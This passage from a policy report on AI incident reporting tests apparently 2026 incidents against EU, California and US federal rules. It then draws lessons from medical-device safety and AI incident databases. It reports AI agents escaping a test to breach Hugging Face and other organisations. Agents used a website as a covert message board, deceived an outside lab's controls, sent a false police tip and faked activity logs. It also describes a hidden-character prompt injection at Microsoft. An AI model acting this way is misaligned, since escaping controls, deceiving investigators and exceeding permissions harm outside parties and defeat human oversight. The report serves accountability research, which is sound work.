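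State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can test the claim.

### The EU's unresolved cases

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but that does not show that the law required it to. A cautious company may report an event that it thinks falls outside the law, and doing so carries little legal risk. The European Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

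Fischer and Presta think the breach was arguably not a "serious incident", because it led to none of the harms the AI Act lists. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had warned that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. For example, the Act does not make clear whether copying private code counts as "serious harm to property". If agents expose personal data, a lawyer could also argue that this breaches EU rules protecting fundamental rights. Hugging Face had not finished checking whether customer data was affected when it published its notice.

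It is harder for OpenAI to argue that the incident fell below the threshold in the code of practice it signed, because the code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. A breach that gives an intruder administrator-level access to part of a company's production systems would seem serious by any reasonable test.

It is also unclear whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers tests. If they are right, some of the riskiest activity could be exempt. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test with safeguards switched off, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that it never intended to release.

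The RubyGems case raises the question of who decides whether an incident meets the reporting threshold. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the event and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly. That is plausible, but the spokesperson's statement is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law, and OpenAI may not have known before September that its agents were involved in the RubyGems attack.

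In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, so the AI Office may learn a lot about containment from the answers without resolving which events companies must report.

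### The incidents against the rules

The table compares each incident with the main definitions. A cell is marked "contested" if officials, lawyers or the company disagree about it, or if the answer depends on disputed facts. The other cells show the result of applying the wording of the rules to the published facts, except where they name an official view. New York's and Illinois' laws would give essentially the same results as California's. The federal column is retrospective for most incidents.

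| Incident | EU AI Act | EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | California's SB 53 | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | **Contested**; OpenAI reported it | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | **Contested**; state officials say no | Control incident |
| RubyGems | **Contested**; OpenAI filed no formal report | **Contested**, because OpenAI has not confirmed an attempt to exploit flaws | No | Probably a control incident |
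| Medicare portal | Probably not | Perhaps, if the breach was serious | No | Probably a control incident |
| Gemini and three companies | **Contested**, for the same reasons as Hugging Face | Perhaps, if the breaches were serious | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| Visa applications | No | No | No | Probably a control incident |
| Philadelphia tip | Probably not | No | No | Perhaps a control incident, if the action was "significant" |

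OpenAI's voluntary framework would probably cover all three of the company's incidents, since the behaviour in each was unexpected. OpenAI published the framework only after those incidents, and it does not bind Google or Anthropic.

California's requirement of death or bodily injury excluded the loss-of-control cases. In the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Medicare portal incidents, agents acted where they had no permission to, but none of the known consequences was physical. One California clause requires no injury, and Arnold and Llerena think its hardest wording for the Hugging Face breach to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Snow's reported statement did not single out any wording.

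The same clause covers only deception of the model's "frontier developer". The false Philadelphia tip misled the police, not Anthropic. The Gemini case shows another gap. If a model deceives an outside laboratory to get past its controls, the clause may not apply, because the controls are not the developer's. Companies often hire outsiders to test their most capable models, so this gap could affect many other incidents.

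Most of the incidents that missed the EU threshold fell outside its list of harms. RubyGems went four days without new registrations. Even if it counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption would have to be "irreversible", and RubyGems reopened. The visa applications harmed nobody's health or property. The Hugging Face incident fell short because the Act's own list does not include cybersecurity breaches, and the exemption for research may also apply.

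The federal definition avoids these problems because its test is whether an agent compromised its operator's controls. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look very much like a control incident, because the model was told to work in a practice environment and moved into a live one. The definition is harder to apply to the tip. If Anthropic had told the model to stay off live websites, sending the tip broke an explicit restriction. If Anthropic had not imagined that the model would contact the police, the answer depends on whether an unstated expectation counts as an implicit control, and whether one false message is a "significant" action. Two careful companies could answer differently, and under voluntary guidance nobody would correct either.

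## Where does the comparison between hospitals and AI developers break down?

The comparison breaks down most clearly when an AI system harms people and neither they nor anyone around them can tell, because hospital reporting depends on somebody noticing that a particular patient's care went wrong. Several other differences are smaller than they look, often because AI development resembles another part of medicine, such as drug safety or clinical trials, more closely than it resembles a hospital ward.

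### Harm without an identifiable patient

WHO's test of whether an event reached the patient works only if someone can say who the patient is. Sebin and Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe a health care algorithm that makes this hard. It used spending on patients to measure how ill they were, and it systematically underestimated illness among Black patients. If a health system spends less on one group at the same level of illness, such an algorithm will rate that group as healthier than it is. No single score looks like an incident, and a patient who misses out on extra care has no reason to suspect the software.

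Even an expert cannot detect some faults from a single case. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, imagine a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 percent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same figure to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. Even ten patients could be enough to reveal the fault, because the chance that seven or more of them would be healthy if the device were accurate is less than one in a thousand. But ten different doctors may each have seen one of those patients, in which case none of them would have anything to report.

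Medicine has faced this problem with drugs for decades. If a drug slightly raises the risk of a heart attack, the heart attacks it causes look like any others, so researchers find the effect by comparing large groups. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* proposes monitoring medical algorithms similarly and notes that doctors also prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. But hospitals record heart attacks whatever the cause, while nobody keeps a comparable record of people who received slightly worse advice from a chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues write that developers may be unable to detect such diffuse harm and depend entirely on reports from the people affected, but those people may not know about it either.

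Many AI incidents, including most of those from 2026, have an identifiable victim. WHO's test works reasonably well for these incidents if "the patient" is taken to mean any outside person or computer system.

### One defect in many copies

A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers only their own patients, while a faulty model can give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks. Suppose an error occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A doctor with 5,000 consultations a year would make it about once in 20 years, while a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would make it about 100 times a day. Reviewers who grade each event separately could therefore rate a defect as minor even if its total harm is large.

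Hospitals also use mass-produced equipment, and a badly designed pump can harm patients at many sites. Copying makes AI incidents easier to deal with in one respect, because a single good report can reveal a defect shared by all copies of a model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then fix every copy at once. Aviation, where aircraft are nearly identical, is therefore a better comparison for these hosted models than hospitals.

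This advantage largely disappears with open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that developers struggle to observe incidents involving such models, and argues that reporting should cover everyone in the supply chain. The copies may also stop being identical. Gailmard and colleagues warn that companies that adapt a general-purpose model can unintentionally weaken its safety features. Updates cause a similar problem for medical devices. Sebin and Sebin cite a finding that 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received a new software version. If a report leaves out the version, nobody can tell whether the defect still exists.

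### Attackers and misusers

Most hospital incidents involve people who were trying to help, whereas some AI incidents involve people who want the system to fail. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness at Microsoft that an attacker could use to hide instructions in characters that a language model can read but that don't appear on a user's screen. Engineers had to change the software to delete these characters from users' requests.

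Attackers can respond to a fix by trying something else, whereas hospital hazards such as wet floors don't adapt. If reports of one kind of attack decline, the fix may have worked, or attackers may have moved to a method that nobody has spotted. Public reports may also have to leave out some details until developers have fixed the weakness.

These are reasons to handle reports of attacks with more care, but they don't require a separate reporting system. WHO's definition of an incident already covers deliberate abuse. Microsoft's engineers recorded malicious users in the same system as worn-out processors and expired passwords, which shows that one system can hold both attacks and ordinary failures.

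A more fundamental difference is that the AI system itself may mislead investigators. Hospitals have to allow for staff who conceal mistakes, but they can usually trust their equipment not to. A broken infusion pump may record the wrong dose, but no training has rewarded it for doing so. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, can give them an incentive to mislead investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to minimise the problem. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

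### Incidents before release

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Matias and Zhang write that AI developers then quickly found, at other firms, similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is some of the best evidence that AI incidents go unreported, although it doesn't show how many do.

A hospital ward has no equivalent of an unreleased AI model, but a clinical trial does, because researchers give volunteers a drug that is not yet on the market and record any harm. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a statistical model that estimates reporting rates at trial sites to find those that may be underreporting.

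An authority could compare AI developers in the same way. Suppose comparable tests usually produce two incident reports per 1,000 runs, and one developer reports none from 5,000 runs. At the usual rate, it would have reported about ten, and the chance of it reporting none is about 1 in 22,000 (*e*^−10). The authority would have good reason to ask how the developer looks for incidents. But this method requires the tests to be comparable, and agents will escape more often from a hacking test than from a spelling test. The usual rate would also be very uncertain, because there are only a few large developers.

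The comparison with clinical trials is imperfect because volunteers agree to the risk, while Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. That lack of consent is a reason to report incidents during testing rather than exempt them. Testing is also hard to separate from release. Chen and colleagues found that 45.9 percent of the generative AI services they studied were still in development or preview, and these services already had incidents that engineers had to resolve.

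### Can developers find incidents in their logs?

Hospital staff report few of the incidents that harm patients. AI developers can log what a model did and search the log automatically, which seems to give them an advantage, but Microsoft's experience suggests that this works less well than one might expect. Chen and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and compared them with incidents in its other cloud services.

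| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that automatic monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to resolve an incident (in a unit the company did not disclose) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Many of the monitors were carried over from older kinds of service and checked for the wrong signs. One raised an alarm if more than 4 percent of calls to a service failed within an hour. A fluent answer that recommends a dangerous dose is not a failed call, so this monitor would miss it. Invalid outputs made up 14.5 percent of the severe incidents that the researchers studied in detail, and it was often users who found them.

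The 38.3 percent is a share of the incidents that Microsoft knew about. It is not a capture rate, because it excludes incidents that both people and monitors missed. Most of the severe incidents were slow services or failed deployments, which software can detect relatively easily, so developers may depend on people even more to detect harmful answers. But the figures come from one company and end in February 2024, and monitoring has probably improved since.

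Hospitals can also search their records by reviewing patients' files. A patient's file may show that the patient collapsed without showing that the dose was wrong, whereas a chatbot's log may include the wrong dose it recommended but not whether the user took it. Sidhu and colleagues add that the signs of an AI incident are often spread across several companies, such as the developer, the cloud provider and the business that built the product. A developer that searches only its own logs will miss the signs in the other companies' records.

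### What reports on medical AI leave out

Medical AI is a useful test because hospitals and device makers already have reporting duties. US manufacturers must tell the FDA if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause such harm.

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI devices. More than 98 percent of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a different set of 691 devices and found reports on only 36 of them. As with hospitals, a high count may only reflect diligent reporting.

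A lack of reports doesn't show that an AI system is safe. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, Ren and colleagues found no report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in a collection from 18 European countries, so an outsider checking these sources would have found no warning. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports, and some manufacturers may have found a fault through their own tests before it affected a patient.

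Many existing reports lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues found that 32 percent gave no date for the event and 73 percent did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 22 and 43 percent for devices in general. The event types were also unreliable. Two reports were labeled "death", although their contents suggested that the device did not contribute to the death. Two others described a system that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. They were labeled "malfunction", which does not indicate that the same failure could kill someone.

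A Reuters investigation shows how little such reports can prove. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), carried by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received eight reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 since. The reports don't show how many operations used the system in each period or whether the AI contributed to the reported problems. Two patients who had strokes allege in lawsuits that it did, but the system's current owner says there is no credible evidence of this.

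Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 of them, about 8 percent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others might describe faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable, or AI errors that the reporter mistook for something else. Outside the United States, it is hard even to find the reports about AI devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the databases of 20 regulators and found that most do not mark which devices use AI.

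*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three of the 1,357 devices. Better reports matter more because researchers did not test these devices thoroughly before release.

### Why staff cannot tell that AI contributed

Suppose an AI tool summarises a patient's notes and leaves out an allergy. A doctor reads the summary and prescribes the wrong antibiotic. If anyone files a report, it will probably describe a prescribing error, because the summary looked normal. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) identifies the failure to connect an event with a device as one cause of under-reporting.

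Some US health systems have added an AI option to their incident forms. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, calls this a "weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), because staff may blame the problem on something else. Duke Health is introducing a similar option and has reviewers with AI expertise examine some of the reports. That should improve the analysis, but it doesn't help with events that nobody flags. Software that automatically recorded which AI tools and versions contributed to a patient's care would be more reliable, because reporters would not need to know this themselves.

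Doctors also miss errors when they know that AI is involved. In simulations that Ratwani described, 75 percent of physicians failed to catch an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites intensive care research suggesting that more automation can make clinicians less able to detect a system's mistakes.

Record review can find some of the problems that staff overlook. Sebin and Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes and may have affected treatment. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious harm attributed to the tool. A count of harmful outputs is therefore a poor estimate of the number of people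 harmed.

No study measures the share of AI incidents that get reported, in medicine or elsewhere. The nearest substitute is *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, which covers medical devices of all kinds. In that review, about 45 percent of health workers had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17 percent had ever reported one. The share of events reported is probably lower than these figures suggest, because they count workers, and someone who reported one event out of ten still counts as having reported.

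ECRI (2026), a patient safety non-profit, expanded its reporting network in August to capture and investigate AI errors in care. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that it also plans to work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want more of the responsibility to fall on developers, whom they consider best equipped to evaluate the tools. The groups are probably right about testing the software, but a developer doesn't know what happened to a patient unless the hospital reports it.

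### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from health care | Does it transfer to AI? | Why, or with what change |
|---|---|---|
| The number of reports is a poor measure of harm | Yes | Reports on AI devices lack the number of uses, and about half of the recalled devices had no report |
| Organisations should search their records as well as wait for reports | With changes | Logs rarely show what happened to people, so developers also need information from customers and users |
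| Near misses are events that did not reach the patient | With changes | The test must cover any outside person or system, and it fails for harm that is visible only in statistics |
| Reporters should give facts, and analysts should choose the labels | With changes | Software should record the AI tool and version, because staff may not know that AI was involved |
| Reports should explain fully what went wrong | With changes | Public versions may have to leave out details that would help attackers |
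| Confidentiality encourages candid reports | With changes | So few companies train the most capable models that removing a name may not hide who reported |
| Each organisation must adapt a lesson to its own conditions | Mostly fails for hosted models | The developer can correct every copy at once, but users of open-weight models must still act themselves |
| Severity can be graded one event at a time | Fails for widely used models | A defect that does little harm each time can do great harm in total |
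| Reporting can begin when a product or service reaches its users | Fails | Agents have breached outside systems during tests |
| Front-line staff can be the main source of reports | Fails | Staff and users often cannot tell that AI contributed, and tests may run with nobody watching |

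## How should an AI incident database classify its records?

Editors should record plain facts about each event in separate fields, such as how far it got and what stopped it, and derive labels like "near miss" from them. The main databases and standards use such labels differently, and as of July 2025 Wei and Heim found no consensus on what an AI incident is. Editors also need a counting rule, because a defect that misleads 40,000 people could be counted as one record or as 40,000.

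### What the main schemes count as an incident

The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or "near harm". Its editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The editors file hazards separately, as "issues". For example, they treat research showing that small changes to street signs can fool software as an issue, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

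An event counts as near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually isn't. This rule keeps out chatbots' routine refusals of dangerous requests, which are too frequent to be worth recording individually. But it also leaves out cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, and in hospitals those are among the most useful near misses.

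The rule is also hard to apply, because Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows. If a clinic employs a pharmacist to check its chatbot's answers and the pharmacist catches an error, an editor could see the pharmacist as an outside factor or as a built-in safeguard. Errors confined to testing are normally excluded too. If an agent escaped a sealed test environment but got no further than its developer's network, the escape would therefore probably not qualify, although it would be a control incident under US federal guidance.

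The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, includes events that could have caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which requires a "sudden" event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. "Sudden" is a poor fit for an algorithm that treats one group slightly worse for years. The publicity requirement reflects where such databases get their material, but it means that an old event can become an incident only when a journalist finds it.

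The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as one that leads to harm and an AI hazard as one that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Hazards include both events and circumstances, so an overdose that somebody stopped at the last moment goes in the same category as a weakness that nobody has triggered. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* also proposes terms for the worst cases, such as "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster", but these don't separate near misses from hazards.

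The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, bases its classification on harm. The AI Incident Database lists four elements of CSET's definition of AI harm: an entity, a harm event or issue that the entity experienced, a direct link to an AI system's behaviour, and the AI system itself. Some incidents in the database don't meet this definition. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* also distinguishes tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur.

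Two other schemes classify incidents but don't define what counts as one. The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether this was intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. The repository also has a separate taxonomy that sorts risks into seven domains. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies incidents by the system's purpose, the technology it used, and what went wrong technically.

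### One event under each scheme

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take ten blood pressure tablets a day instead of one. She asks her pharmacist for more tablets, and he corrects the advice before she takes any extra. A newspaper reports the story.

| Scheme | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident, as near harm | Somebody outside the clinic's system prevented a credible harm |
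| AIAAIC | Unclear | The event became public and could have caused harm, but it was hardly a disruption or crisis |
| OECD | Hazard | Nobody came to harm |
| CSET | Near miss, with possible tangible harm | An overdose could have injured the patient |
| MIT, causes | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The taxonomy applies whether or not anyone came to harm |
| MIT, domains | Misinformation or system failure | An editor could defend either |
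| GMF | Giving medical advice, with a language model; technical failure uncertain | The newspaper doesn't know why the chatbot got the dose wrong |

If the patient had taken the tablets and fainted, the AI Incident Database, the OECD and CSET would all have recorded harm. If the clinic's own software had blocked the message, the AI Incident Database would probably have excluded the event, while the OECD could still have called it a hazard. The schemes therefore disagree mainly about events without harm, and a researcher who merges their "incidents" will get near misses from one source and none from another. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also differ in structure and level of detail, which makes merging their records harder.

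### Recording facts in separate fields

The differences matter less if editors record the facts behind the labels. Six fields would cover most of them.

| Field | Entry for the chatbot's advice |
|---|---|
| Stage reached | The advice reached the patient, but she took no extra tablets |
| Actual harm | None known |
| Potential harm | Fainting, possibly death |
| Cause | The chatbot gave the wrong dose; the technical reason is unknown |
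| Detection | The pharmacist questioned her request for more tablets |
| Safeguard | The pharmacist's judgement, outside the clinic's system |

Users who prefer the OECD's definition can then select every record with actual harm. Those looking for near harm as the AI Incident Database defines it can select records with no actual harm, a credible potential harm and an outside safeguard. To cover agents as well, the stage field would need to show whether an event stopped at the operator's controls, got past them but stayed inside the organisation, or reached an outside person or system. Users could then search separately for near misses in WHO's sense and control near-misses in the US federal sense. The detection field would also fill a gap in WHO's Minimal Information Model.

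Potential harm is the weakest of the six fields because it requires a guess, and the administrators of the British railway scheme could not rate it reliably. The rating should be easier if the editor considers only what would probably have happened if the safeguard named in the record had failed. For the chatbot, the answer is an overdose of a known drug. For the agent that ended up in a company's server, nobody may know, and the editor should be able to leave the field blank.

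Harm is difficult to grade even after it has happened. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and distinguishes ten types of harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of criteria with similar severity levels on ten cases. A wave of deepfake images made without consent and a case of psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 in several categories but never reached 4, although regulators treated both as severe. Those criteria had no way to combine harms of different types. Adding the scores would be arbitrary, since three moderate harms don't obviously equal one catastrophe. It seems better to keep the scores separate and let editors flag cases where they understate the overall harm.

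More fields also mean more work for volunteers. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). If each of the six fields took five minutes, filling them in for those incidents would take 600 hours, and twice that if a second person checked every entry. According to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), the database had 6,173 reports by May 2026. Anyone may submit a report, but people must review it. Even research centres find this kind of work hard to sustain. CSET applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

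### A short compulsory core

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) offers one way to limit the work. The OECD cut 88 initial criteria for describing AI systems and incidents to 29 and made seven of them compulsory. The framework is meant to let countries collect comparable reports while deciding for themselves how to respond.

A volunteer database could require a date, a short description, the system involved, the stage reached, the actual harm and a source. The stage and the harm should be required because most of the competing definitions depend on them. Cause, detection, safeguard and potential harm could wait until somebody knows more. Sidhu and colleagues similarly propose separate initial, follow-up and final reports, with reporters marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

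People fill in optional fields unevenly, and the gaps can look like trends. Editors of the AI Incident Database are supposed to name the system involved in each new incident if the evidence allows, but they don't have to research it when they correct an old record for another reason. A search for a particular kind of system may therefore find more incidents in recent years only because editors now label it more often. The database could publish the share of records with each field completed for each year. It should also distinguish "unknown", meaning that an editor looked and found nothing, from a blank that nobody has tried to fill.

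A core is most useful if several databases share it. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* calls for a standard classification and cites health care's voluntary systems, which missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. But a standard is slow to change, and a core that suits chatbots in 2026 may contain the wrong questions for later systems. This is another reason to keep the core short and factual. A question such as "Did it reach anyone?" will probably stay useful for longer than a list of technologies.

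### How sure is anyone about the cause?

Newspaper reports often establish that an AI system was involved without showing why it failed. In GMF, coders therefore mark each technical label as "known" or "potential" and record the passage that supports it, along with their reasons. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* recommends such labels partly because some facts will never come out, even if the law requires companies to report. A company may have overwritten its logs, for example, or a customer may have modified the model.

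The labels let a researcher report a range. If 50 records list bad training data as a known cause and another 30 list it as a potential one, the researcher can say it was a cause in 50 to 80 records, provided that coders considered it in every record. Editors should label the AI's involvement, its contribution to the harm and the technical cause separately, because some may be more certain than others. In the chatbot example, an AI system was certainly involved and certainly gave the wrong dose, but the reason for the error is a guess.

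"Potential" can describe anything from a near certainty to a remote possibility, and people who quote the totals may omit the label. Percentages would look more precise, but coders would mostly be inventing them. A middle category such as "probable" might help if coders can apply it consistently.

Certainty labels would also improve corrections. At present, if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify the record or remove it. The total for a past year can then shrink without explanation. Editors could instead keep the record and change its label to "disproved", which would preserve its history and still let researchers exclude it.

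### Using several taxonomies at once

The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies, according to its *List of taxonomies*. This means a regulator can search for every case of financial loss, and an engineer can search for every failure caused by poor training data.

No taxonomy covers the whole database. In 2024, GMF labels covered 188 of more than 750 incidents. Suppose CSET's labels covered 300 of the 750 and the two teams had chosen their incidents independently. Only about 75 incidents would have both sets of labels (188 × 300 / 750), which is too few to learn much about which failures cause which harms. The real overlap may be larger if both teams began with the oldest records, but we would learn little about today's systems from those incidents.

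Language models can fill the gaps cheaply. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses one to classify the database's raw reports by type, severity and possible cause. Taxonomies also become easier to revise, since a program can relabel the whole archive in a day. They do get revised. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* gives the MIT domain taxonomy 23 subdomains, and Sidhu and colleagues give it 24. If editors apply a new category only to new records, the problem it describes will seem new. Sidhu and colleagues add that a list of technologies written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most current incidents under "other".

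The drawback is that a model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas different volunteers make different mistakes. Publishing which model version assigned each label and having people check a random sample of labels would make repeated mistakes easier to find.

### One defect, 40,000 users

Suppose a database records 100 incidents in its first year, each affecting one person. The next year it records 80 such incidents, plus a defect that makes a chatbot give wrong medical advice to 40,000 users.

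| Counting rule | First year | Second year | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record for each defect | 100 | 81 | Down 19% |
| One record for each user misled | 100 | 40,080 | Up about 400-fold |
| One parent record with a count | 100 records, 100 people | 81 records, 40,080 people | Fewer incidents, many more people affected |

Keeping one record for each defect would hide the worst event of the two years, because the total would still fall. Keeping one for each user would make that defect obscure every other incident, and no volunteer could write 40,000 descriptions. A parent record with a count seems the best of the three, because it keeps the numbers of both defects and users, so whoever draws the graph can choose which to show.

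Of the 40,000 users, perhaps 800 followed the advice and 30 fell ill, so a parent record should state which of these groups it counts. It should also name the source of the number and give a range if the number is an estimate. The record should have both a start and an end date. The AI Incident Database normally dates an ongoing event by its first harm, so a defect that ran from November to March would be assigned entirely to the earlier year.

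Parent records can also lead to double counting. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a whole campaign and another for a notable event within it. If three of the 40,000 users went to hospital and each had a separate record, the four records would cover 40,000 people, but adding up their counts would give 40,003. A program could subtract the duplicates if the records were linked.

Editors can group events only if they know the events share a cause, and they often don't know this. The AI Incident Database calls a separate event a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If nobody knows which system was involved, editors normally use a looser link. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping events that share technical, capability or contextual causes within a set period. They note that EU rules already require financial firms to combine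 related computer incidents with the same root cause. Grouping can also change severity scores. In their deepfake case, a system produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, and each image might have scored only 2 or 3 on its own.

Some harms continue over time and are spread across a large population, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, so there are no separate events to group. Gomez and colleagues call these harms "standing conditions". If a study of such a harm identified no particular cases, the AI Incident Database would file it as an issue, alongside harms that haven't happened yet. A separate type of record, with a rate that editors update, would be more accurate, but editors would need a published source for the rate, usually the developer.

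### What the counting rule does to real data

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, to find out how often chatbots encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The table shows how much the answer depends on what one counts.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
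|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold rise |
| Harms described in those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold rise |
| Matching records in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold rise |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3-fold rise |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold rise |
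| Those conversations as a share of all relevant ones | About 60% | About 33% | Fall of almost half |

Two of the 12 records from 2025 account for nearly all of the 5,000-fold rise. One concerns OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerns a survey of harmful chatbot personas. Neither is an individual case, so a database that added up the counts would mostly measure whether someone published a large number that year.

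The last row suggests that chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew, because the number of relevant conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million. This comparison is the most informative in the table but not the most certain, because Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot and assumed that OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations reflect ordinary ones. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave 59 percent weight to the conclusion that harm per conversation fell as use grew, 10 percent to the conclusion that both rose, and 32 percent to the data supporting neither.

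### Testing a scheme before using it

Before adopting a scheme, a database should have several people code the same cases independently, then measure how often they agree. It can use Cohen's kappa, as the studies of WHO's categories did. Kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two volunteers each sort 100 events into near misses, no-harm incidents and harmful incidents.

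| | Second coder: near miss | Second coder: no harm | Second coder: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: near miss** | 28 | 12 | 0 | 40 |
| **First coder: no harm** | 12 | 16 | 2 | 30 |
| **First coder: harmful** | 0 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| **Total** | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

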